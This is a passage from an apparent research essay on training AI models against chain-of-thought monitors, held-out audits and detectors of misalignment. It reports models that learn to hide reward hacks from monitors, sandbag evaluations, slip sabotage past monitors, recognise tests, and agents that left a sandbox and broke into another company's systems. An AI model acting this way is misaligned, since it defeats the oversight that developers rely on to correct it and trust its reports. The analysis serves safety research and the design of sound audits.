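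- It graded reasoning on purpose in several experiments, all but one of which exposed more samples than any of the released models had. These amounts did not change the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured.

OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused him about deploying these models.

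These tests could still miss small or very specific effects. Two graders that both ignore the reasoning may disagree on perhaps 3% of responses because their prompts differ. A comparison with that much noise can't rule out that the reasoning changed 1% of the scores. A policy could also learn to leave out one rare kind of statement without changing its overall monitorability score.

Redwood Research gives an example in which the policy mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marks it down only there. That would be 0.0015% of all trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking ($1.5\% \times 0.1\%$; the review gives a figure ten times larger, apparently by a slip). But a tiny share of a very large run can still be a lot of training. If the run contained ten trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), as the review supposes, this example would involve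 150 million of them. If the reasoning instead changed the score in 1% of the affected trajectories, the figure would be

$$1\% \times 1.5\% \times 10^{13} = 1.5 \times 10^{9}$$

For comparison, one of Wong and colleagues' coding runs would total only about 100 million tokens, even at 1,000 tokens per response. So small experiments may not show how much exposure is safe at frontier scale.

The reviewer estimates around a 3% chance that the accident taught these models to suppress such statements. He thinks a monitor would probably still catch harmful actions in that case. The developer would mainly lose evidence of the model's goals, and later models trained on its outputs could learn the same behavior. He also says the disclosure would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of cherry-picking its evidence.

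### Similar accidents at Anthropic

Anthropic has had at least three such incidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The Claude Opus 4 incident seems to have happened because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid grading the reasoning.

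Redwood Research argues that checking 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have caught the larger error, provided the checker knew what to look for. If 8% of samples include the reasoning, the chance of finding none in 100 is $0.92^{100}$, or about one in 4,000. For the smaller error, which has a rate of 0.01%, a sample of 100 would find it only 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would take about 30,000 samples. An automatic test scales better. The developer changes only the reasoning in a stored transcript and checks whether the score changes.

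These incidents did little damage to Anthropic's safety claims because, as Redwood Research notes, the company's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning. The wider concern is that a developer may treat a signal as untouched by training when it isn't, and outsiders can't easily find out. For example, the same Redwood article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training, before OpenAI made its own disclosure.

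### Aligned, orthogonal and conflicting rewards

Strong pressure made the reasoning misleading in Baker and colleagues' experiment, but the accidental leaks had no clear effect. The cases differ in the amount of exposure and in what the grader rewards.

Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, split the reward into two parts:

$$r = r_{\text{output}}(y) + r_{\text{reasoning}}(c)$$

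Here $y$ is the output and $c$ is the text of the reasoning. The output reward favours whatever computation leads to a rewarded answer, and the reasoning reward depends only on the text. The reasoning becomes misleading if no text can both earn the reasoning reward and describe the computation that earns the output reward.

| Relation between the rewards | Example | Effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
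| Aligned: text that scores well leads to better answers | Rewarding sound steps in a proof | Improves it |
| Orthogonal: an accurate description can also score well | Rewarding reasoning in capital letters | None |
| In conflict: an accurate description can't score well | Penalising any mention of a hack that the tests reward | Reduces it |

Kaufmann and colleagues tested these predictions on two tasks, keeping track of a series of coin flips and inserting a backdoor into code. Monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. A length penalty was a conflicting reward on the coin task because it led the policy to use abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was tracking. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise. Models start with a strong tendency to write down the steps they rely on, which takes considerable pressure to overcome.

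Whether a penalty conflicts with the output reward depends on both the task and the monitor. In Baker and colleagues' tasks, editing the tests earned the output reward but the monitor penalized writing about it, so only a policy that cheated without mentioning it could earn the reward and avoid the penalty. If the tests had been secure, honest work would have been the only way to pass, and the monitor would not have penalized a description of it. Closing a loophole should therefore stop the hack and also reduce the pressure to hide cheating in the reasoning.

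The framework also suggests why accidental grading might do little harm. A grader that scores answer quality usually doesn't give higher scores to reasoning that hides how the policy reached its answer. Conflict arises only when the reasoning mentions something the grader penalizes and the policy can keep doing it without mentioning it.

A weak judge could also create conflict by mistake. If it flags honest reasoning about the tests as suspicious, a policy that needs that reasoning is rewarded for leaving it out. This would resemble the run in which Wong and colleagues' probe flagged mostly honest responses and then lost much of its recall. The framework assumes that the reasoning starts out transparent and that the policy needs it for the task, which was probably not true of Baker and colleagues' simplest cheats.

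### How much exposure is too much?

The earlier model of two kinds of hack can show roughly how exposure matters. Suppose the reasoning reveals 95 of every 100 hacks and conceals five. A share $e$ of responses goes to a grader that sees the reasoning, and this grader subtracts a penalty $P$ from a share $c$ of the hacks whose reasoning reveals them. The evasion gain is then $ecP$ on average, and the odds that a hack is concealed grow as

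$$\frac{5}{95}\,e^{\,(ecP)\,t}$$

where the $e$ at the base of the power is the usual mathematical constant. Concealed hacks become as common as revealed ones at $t = \ln 19/(ecP)$. With $P = 3$, this gives:

| Exposure | Average evasion gain | Training time until half the hacks are concealed |
|---|---|---|
| Every response graded, every revealed hack penalised | 3 | 1 |
| 8% graded, every revealed hack penalised | 0.24 | 12 |
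| 1.5% graded, every revealed hack penalised | 0.045 | 65 |
| 1.5% graded, 1% of revealed hacks penalised | 0.00045 | 6,500 |

The lighter exposures would have almost no effect in a run just long enough for the full penalty to make the reasoning misleading, but even the lightest could matter in a run thousands of times longer. The starting share of concealed hacks makes much less difference. Lowering it from one in 20 to one in 1,000 would multiply every time in the table by about 2.3.

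Redwood Research similarly assumes that the effect is proportional to how much of the variation in reward comes from the reasoning, and says it knows of no strong evidence against this. The real effect could still be smaller or larger. The resistance that Kaufmann and colleagues observed would slow the change, especially on tasks the policy can't do without written reasoning. GRPO could speed it up, because it amplifies small differences in score when every response to a prompt passes the tests.

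A comment under Redwood Research's article quotes a passage saying that Anthropic's larger error affected only computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. The share of graded reasoning in those areas could therefore have been well above the 8% average.

### Pressure from grading only the output

Hiding the reasoning from graders removes the direct pressure but some indirect pressure remains. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways in which a monitor that sees only the output can still affect the reasoning. One is generalisation: a policy that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well. The other follows from the update formula. The probability of a response is the probability of its reasoning times the probability of its output given that reasoning,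 so the update is proportional to

$$A\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)\right]$$

The advantage $A$ multiplies both terms, even if the grader never saw $c$. If innocent-looking reasoning tends to produce outputs that the monitor accepts, training reinforces that style of reasoning too. The paper proposes a remedy for each problem.

Such effects may explain more than the accidents do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put much less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents are not the main cause. He points out that Anthropic's models don't clearly separate their reasoning from their output and sometimes reason in the output, where graders see it.

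Some of the pressure on the reasoning comes from decisions unrelated to misbehaviour. Penalising long reasoning makes the policy cheaper to run, but Baker and colleagues warn that it could move more of the reasoning into the model's activations, which a monitor that reads text can't see. Developers may also want to train the reasoning to be suitable for users. A separate model could write a summary for users instead, so the original reasoning wouldn't need that training.

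The evidence on ordinary reinforcement learning is more reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that training at frontier scale did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully, and that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), however, called monitorability fragile and listed further scaling of reinforcement learning and new model architectures among the things that could weaken it.

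### Current practice at OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises. OpenAI recommends hiding the policy's reasoning from automated graders but still tuning them to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. It also recommends a separate live monitoring system with high recall that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the affected run. A policy trained this way loses reward for hacks visible in its actions, while its reasoning is used only to raise alarms. The guidelines don't cover deployment, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

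Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI already monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs. Probes first check the model's activations for patterns, then reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript before the system alerts a person. When a model in training reached the live internet in September, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in. That result is weaker evidence, because OpenAI built the system after the incident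 and knew what it had to catch.

These monitors depend on reasoning that has become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This would fit Kaufmann and colleagues' view that reasoning is hardest to disguise when the policy depends on it.

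OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security rules less often than Sol. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from the system card that also reports a decline on the company's standard evaluations. The card describes the decrease as "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

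The safety overview does not attribute the decline to grading. Astra's architecture has caused separate concern. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), the model uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing each word. The experts Fortune quotes feared that other companies would take the technique further until people could no longer read the reasoning at all, which a rule about graders would not prevent. They did not claim that the technique had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

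OpenAI has since added more checks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, says the company evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment. Two days earlier, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Assessors with access to training data could check what the graders received, which outsiders could not do when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their accidents.

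By the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, had proposed shared limits on model capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). To pass the first limit and build more capable models, a developer would have to meet criteria centred on how well people can monitor its models. OpenAI chose this focus because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

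## Held-out audits and what to keep out of training

A developer can also apply a judge to a whole trained model and refuse to release the model if it fails. This held-out audit gives the policy no feedback, but the developer can use the results to decide which model to keep and what to change before the next run.

### From flagged responses to a failed model

A judge that is unreliable on single responses can still be a good test of a whole model, because it can read many responses. Suppose the judge in the running example reads 1,000 responses from a finished policy, and the policy fails if the judge flags more than 70. A policy that never hacks gets about 50 flags and almost always passes. One that hacks in 5% of its responses gets about 88 and fails 97% of the time.

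These figures depend on the judge's recall of 80%. If the policy has learned to evade this judge and recall has fallen to 40%, the same amount of hacking produces about 68 flags, and the policy fails the audit only 35% of the time. Reading more responses would help at that recall, but not at 5%, where the judge flags hacks no more often than honest responses.

### Rejecting models instead of training them to pass

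Matt MacDermott argues for keeping the test out of training in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a post that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises. He was answering the view that a developer who detects misalignment must either stop developing AI or train against the detector. His alternative is to discard the model and try another training idea. The argument has three premises:

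- One training idea in ten produces an aligned model, meaning one whose aims match the developer's.
- The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones.
- The test is easy to circumvent. For every misaligned model that fails, a small change to its weights would give a misaligned model that passes.

Out of 100 attempts, ten give an aligned model on average, and nine of those pass. The other 90 give a misaligned model, and nine of those pass too. So

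$$P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

Since 18% of attempts pass, the developer needs $1/0.18 \approx 5.6$ attempts on average.

If the developer instead penalises failing the test during training, the easiest way for a misaligned model to avoid the penalty is the small change that lets it pass. Nearly every model then passes, and about 10% are aligned, as before. MacDermott presents the 50% as following from the premises and the 10% as a guess about where training would lead.

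He compares the methods to two ways of looking for a French speaker. Someone who stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence will probably find one, but a poster offering a million pounds for the translation will attract people who looked it up.

Rejection still selects for faults that the test misses. Misaligned models that pass the test make up 9% of all attempts but 50% of accepted ones. However, rejection also makes passing aligned models more common by the same factor, whereas a penalty turns misaligned models that the test could have caught into ones it can't catch.

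### Are the attempts really independent?

A developer who repeats a run with a new random seed is retrying the same idea. On Wong and colleagues' standard coding problems, every unmonitored run ended in hacking, so any run that passed an audit would be one whose hacks the judge had missed. On their easier problems, 40% of the runs stayed honest, and a test as accurate as MacDermott's would raise that share to 86% among the runs that passed.

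Training ideas can also fail together, because the same people thought of them or because they rely on the same mistaken assumption. The table gives the probability that the first model to pass is aligned in three situations where 10% of ideas work on average.

| How ideas succeed | Passes on the first attempt | Passes on the third attempt | Passes eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has its own 10% chance | 50% | 50% | 50% |
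| Even odds that a fifth of them work or that none do | 50% | 44% | 35% |
| A 10% chance that all work, otherwise none do | 50% | 1% | 10% |

In the last row, retrying until something passes gains nothing, because a model eventually passes whether or not any idea works. Each failure is evidence that the developer is in the bad case, so any audit report should include the number of rejected models. MacDermott answered this objection by saying that testing matters when some ideas work and others don't, and that he doubts every idea would work even if alignment turns out to be easy. That is a fair defence of testing, but it doesn't justify the 50% figure.

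A developer may also be unable to afford enough runs to get a model that passes. With three runs, there is a 55% chance that none passes. Only about 1% of failing models are aligned, so releasing one would be worse than releasing an untested model, if the developer used both with equal care.

### When few ideas work

MacDermott also gives a case where his method helps very little. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned.

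Several weak tests can do better than one. Suppose each test passes 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, and their errors are independent. If 1% of all models are aligned, 56% of those that pass seven such tests would be. But only one attempt in 118 would pass all seven, and that is far too many full training runs for any developer. Even a perfect test would need 100 attempts on average to find an aligned model, because auditing doesn't change the share of attempts that produce one.

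### When training on the test could be better

A reply to MacDermott starts from this limitation. Write $A$ for an aligned model and $T$ for passing the test. Under any method of training,

$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\neg A \mid T)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \times \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \neg A)}$$

The first factor on the right is the odds of alignment before the audit. The other, the likelihood ratio, measures how much a pass tells the developer. Training on the test usually lowers the likelihood ratio, but it may also make alignment more likely in the first place. What matters is the product:

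| Use of the test | Aligned before the audit | Likelihood ratio | Aligned among models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held out | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| In training, teaches only evasion | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| In training, teaches some of each | 40% | 3 | 67% |
| In training, mostly teaches alignment | 60% | 1 | 60% |

The numbers in the last two rows are invented, but training could plausibly produce them. Early in training, a model may be unable to fake a test that it could easily fake later. If its values form early and then persist, training on the test at that stage might shape them, even though the finished model could pass the test whatever its values were. Cundy and Gleave's results with an accurate lie detector suggest that something like this can happen.

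The reply also questions how much the third premise proves. Passing and failing misaligned models may lie close together in weight space, but the other training objectives may already favour one over the other. A one-unit penalty for failing changes little if those objectives favour the failing model by ten units, but it could push the model straight into evasion if they favour neither.

However, a developer can't tell from the test itself which row of the table applies. When nearly every model passes, the pass rate looks the same whether 10% or 60% are aligned. The reply recommends using good tests on runs the developer intends to throw away, learning which training ideas work, and then using the best ones in the run that counts. This needs a test that training hasn't already compromised, so it supports holding some tests back even if others go into the reward.

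### How repeated audits lose their value

MacDermott's calculation also assumes that developers don't use earlier validation scores to choose what to try next. He acknowledges that in practice researchers do, and that they usually aim for the highest score they can get instead of stopping at a threshold. He thinks this still has a lot in common with trying ideas at random, and that overfitting to validation data is much less of a problem in practice than overfitting to training data.

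The volume of feedback is one reason to agree. A developer might have a few dozen audit results to guide changes to training, whereas a penalty attaches a verdict to each of the 102,400 responses in one of Wong and colleagues' coding runs. The form of the feedback matters too. If an auditor reports only "pass" or "fail" and the developer stops at the first pass, every earlier result is a failure. The developer could therefore have written the whole list of attempts in advance, so the results can't steer that list towards the test's blind spot.

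An auditor who hands over the failed transcripts gives away much more. The developer may use them to find the real cause of a failure, or may add training examples that correct the behaviour only on prompts like those in the audit. Suppose developers keep making changes of the second kind. Aligned models are still 10% of attempts and still pass 90% of the time, but misaligned models pass more and more often:

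| Misaligned models that pass | Aligned among models that pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% |

By the last row the audit is useless, although the reward never included a verdict. A developer who watches only the pass rate would see it rise from 18% to 90% and might mistake this for progress on alignment.

Auditing many candidates creates a separate problem, even without steering. If a developer audits 20 misaligned models and each has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$. Statisticians face the same problem when they test many hypotheses on one dataset. Beren Millidge, whom the synthesis essay quotes, suggests borrowing their remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk at 10% with 20 candidates, the audit could pass a misaligned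 model only 0.5% of the time. Millidge also proposes examining models more strictly the more rounds of fine-tuning they have had, and reserving some data or interpretability tools that developers never train against. Developers would abandon the whole process if any reserved check failed.

Zvi Mowshowitz takes a stricter view in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects the monitored model or another one as pressure against the monitor. He quotes a joke whose point is that selection pressure remains even when the gradient, the signal that updates the weights, can't reach the chain of thought. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares the process to natural selection. Training produces new bad behaviours and the detector removes the ones it finds, so after many generations the remaining ones are those it can't detect.

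Both are right about the direction of the pressure. MacDermott's point is about its size, which on the figures above depends mostly on how many models a developer audits and how much each result reveals. No experiment has measured how quickly an audit loses value when developers reuse it in the ordinary way, with full access to the failed transcripts.

### A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes

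The obvious remedy for a worn-out audit is another judge. Suppose half the models that passed MacDermott's test are aligned, and a second test with the same accuracy now examines them. If the correlation between the two tests' errors is $r$, both for aligned and for misaligned models, the share of aligned models among those that pass both is

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1r}{1 + r}$$

With independent errors the share rises from 50% to 90%. At $r = 0.21$, the average correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured between judges, it is 76%, and at $r = 0.6$ it is 60%. At $r = 1$ the second test repeats the first and the share stays at 50%. (Hossain and colleagues measured errors on single items, so their figure is only a rough guide to tests of whole models.)

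Training against one judge can also weaken a second one. In Wong and colleagues' runs, this happened to held-out judges much larger than the policy. A weak judge held back for the audit might do no better if it reads the same text with the same instructions.

A different kind of judge may still work well. Jiang and colleagues' probe did so after the policy had learned to reword its cheats, because it relied on something that rewording didn't change. When developers choose a judge to keep out of training, the information it uses therefore probably matters more than who built it or how accurate it was before training.

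A commenter on the synthesis essay proposes a direct way to check this. Developers could train a model against one of several methods for detecting misalignment, then measure how much the bad behaviour declines and how much worse the other methods become at detecting what remains. Wong and colleagues' comparison is a small version of that experiment for language model judges. From a fuller version, developers would learn which detectors they can hold in reserve when they train against another.

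### Audits that the model recognises

A model can defeat a test it wasn't trained on if it can tell that it is being tested. Yudkowsky warned of this in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that a system that understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to deceive, so inspecting that behaviour won't reveal what the system is hiding.

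Current models recognise many tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, Anthropic found that this model's internal recognition of evaluations grew stronger during training. When researchers suppressed the recognition, the model mentioned being tested less often and sometimes misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so the finding is evidence that the tests overstated how well the model behaves, not that it was secretly hostile.

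*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly reports that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. Training the awareness away would have the same problem as training against a detector, because the model might remain aware but stop showing it.

In MacDermott's terms, a capable misaligned model may pass far more than 10% of the time. Redwood Research makes this criticism of a report on Claude Mythos Preview. If the model had become misaligned, the same failure would probably have made the assessment of it less reliable too, so the developer can't treat alignment and the audit as independent safeguards. The report cited auditing games, in which auditors look for a fault that someone has planted in a model. Auditors in those games had failed to catch a deliberately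 misaligned model of about Mythos's ability. Redwood Research thinks other developers' assessments often have worse versions of these problems.

A stronger judge wouldn't necessarily help here, since the model adapts to the test situation rather than to the judge. Auditing records of ordinary use might help more, because they contain no staged situation for the model to recognise. A weak judge needs little enough compute to read these records in bulk.

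### Which detectors should stay out of training?

A developer with several detectors has to choose which ones to train on and which to reserve. Mowshowitz would train only on the final output, because he thinks the information other techniques reveal is scarce and that training on it uses it up. Under this rule, the developer could use a weak model's verdicts on outputs as reward, but its verdicts on the chain of thought only for audits.

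Yudkowsky's objection is similar, but he expects less from held-out audits. He argues that developers who learn that their moderately capable model is planning to kill them still wouldn't know how to build a stronger one that isn't, so an audit can at best stop a release.

Neel Nanda questions whether there is a good reason to treat outputs and internals so differently. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he points out that internals may reveal things that are hard to specify from behaviour, such as whether the model acted well only because it thought someone was watching. He also thinks a detector needs to be very robust only if the model can't do well on the task without evading it. If the model could also do well honestly, evasion just has to be harder to learn than the honest solution. This fits the finding that policies hacked less on easier problems.

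Nanda worries more about detectors that developers retrain during the run. A policy that adapts to one frozen probe may leave enough information in its activations for a new probe to work afterwards. If developers retrain the probe every 100 steps, the policy faces pressure to become unreadable to probes in general. Retraining probably makes the detector a better training signal, so developers would have a reason to choose the more damaging version.

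Nanda presented these as guesses that need testing. One of his open questions was how much harder a probe is to break if the policy receives only a score, without gradients through the probe that show exactly how to change the policy's activations. Wong and colleagues, including Nanda, later found that an ordinary reward penalty was enough to shift a policy's activations away from a probe. They didn't test whether a new probe trained on the finished policy would have recovered the lost recall, which is the part of his argument that matters most for audits.

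Bronson Schoen replied to Nanda that the objection to training on internals isn't arbitrary, because developers need a held-out detector. Reasoning comes before behaviour, and internal activations come before both. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can, at least in principle, check the internals. A developer who trains on the internals has nothing earlier left to check. If the bad signs disappear, the developer can't tell whether the model has improved or has only become harder to read.

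Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already proved that it hides misbehaviour. He thinks they should first have to show that it doesn't. He cites Anthropic's early training on the chain of thought, and OpenAI's use of deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about safety rules, without published measurements of how it affects monitoring. The accidental grading that both companies later disclosed is another reason to require proof, because a detector can stop being held out without anyone intending it.

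Nanda answered that "internals" covers many detectors. If a linear probe fails, a non-linear one may still work, and losing the signal for one concept needn't affect the others. He also doubts that interpretability is ready to be the tool held out for audits. He knows of no lie detector he trusts, and developers' use of such tools in published safety assessments was still experimental. Keeping a tool out of training has little value if it can't yet support an audit.

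Nanda and Schoen disagree less than the phrase "most forbidden technique" suggests. Nanda wants researchers to find out what training on internals does, and Schoen wants evidence before anyone relies on it. Neither claims that a developer can safely train on every detector at once. Nanda also thought frontier developers were unlikely to adopt the technique soon because it would complicate their training systems, though a commenter familiar with large codebases estimated that the work would take a few days at most.

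### The case for training on several detectors at once

The synthesis essay comes closer to that claim. It proposes training on a varied set of detectors whose blind spots barely overlap, so that honest behaviour is easier to learn than a way past all of them. Its main evidence is an Anthropic experiment, *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to put backdoors into code without alerting monitors. The result depended on which monitors it trained against:

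| Monitor in training | What the policy learned |
|---|---|
| Reads only the final code | To reason its way to more sophisticated backdoors |
| Reads the reasoning and the code | To argue that the backdoor was harmless |
| Both | No way to use reasoning for better backdoors without alerting the reasoning monitor |

This is encouraging, particularly since the researchers rewarded the misbehaviour directly. But a more capable policy might find a way past both monitors where this one failed, and the essay doesn't say how the monitors compared with the policy in ability. The experiment also supports keeping some monitors out of training. According to the essay, when the policy trained only against the reasoning monitor, the monitor that read the final code remained useful for evaluation.

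The essay favours other responses to a flag over a simple penalty. For example, a judge could describe the misbehaviour at several levels of generality, and the developer could turn those descriptions into principles and train the model to follow them. This might correct variants that the judge would have missed. The essay is fairly favourable to training away careless work and reward hacking, but says that developers who catch a model scheming against them should probably not deploy it.

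The essay is less firm about holding some detectors back. Its author thinks this may be very important, but also finds it plausible that developers could train on all of them if they are diverse enough. Commenters objected strongly. One wrote that without a held-out measurement, a developer cannot know whether training produced good behaviour or hidden misbehaviour, and that keeping one is basic practice in machine learning. The author replied that developers can also reason about what a training method is likely to teach, and that parents don't usually leave out part of a child's upbringing to test the rest.

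The comparison with parents is weak because parents keep seeing the child in situations they didn't arrange, which amounts to a held-out test. The commenters have the better argument. Using diverse detectors may well reduce evasion, but a developer who trains on all of them has none left to test whether it did.

Steven Byrnes suggests a different division in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. On the synthesis essay's account of his view, the human brain learns its beliefs from errors in predicting what it senses. Rewards based on the content of those beliefs change only its desires, so they can't push the brain toward misleading beliefs that look good. An AI built the same way could learn from a detector without learning to corrupt what the detector reads. That would require separating the weights that hold beliefs from those that hold desires,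 which the essay's author thinks would be very hard in a neural network.

A simpler safeguard is to keep the earlier model. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* would let a company train on interpretability tools if it evaluates the version from before that training, trusts the new version no more than the old one, and offers both to the public on equal terms. Evaluating the old version shows what problems existed before the training, but it can't reveal any that the training introduced.

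### Training a correction after the flag

A proposal from July 2025, called "add, don't replace", tries to improve what the user receives without training away the behaviour that the monitor detects. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of a model's responses. The developer leaves the first response as it is and trains the model to produce a second one after a flag. There are two versions:

- A message asks the model to try again without misbehaving. The developer rewards the second response if the monitor accepts it, and blocks the update from reinforcing or discouraging the first.
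- The developer trains a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, against the monitor. The original model writes every first response, and the adapter switches on only after a flag.

The monitor should keep flagging about 5% of first responses, so the developer still has a measure of the problem and a list of cases to examine more closely. The adapter version gives a stronger guarantee because the original weights never change. In the other version, the same weights produce both responses, so what the model learns for the second could affect the first. A fall in the flag rate would be a sign of this, and the developer could then use an adapter to prevent it.

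The evasion gain is zero for the first response but not for the second. The correction is rewarded for satisfying the monitor, so the model may learn to hide the fault instead of removing it. In the running example, the judge flags 88 of 1,000 first responses, and 40 of those are hacks. If every correction hid its hack, users would receive 50 undetected hacks, made up of these 40 and the ten the judge originally missed. Unlike a penalty on the first response, though, retrying leaves the developer a list of responses to check. The 40 hidden hacks would be among the 88 retried responses, so a reviewer or a held-out judge could concentrate on those.

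The method doesn't help with the ten hacks that the judge missed at the outset. It also doesn't stop the original model from getting worse, so if reinforcement learning on faulty tests continues, hacking will keep spreading in the first responses. The method therefore suits a model that has finished its main training better than one still in it. The proposal included no experiments, and there seems to be no published test of it. A useful test would measure how often a judge that wasn't used to train the corrections finds them honest, and whether the flag rate on first responses stays constant.
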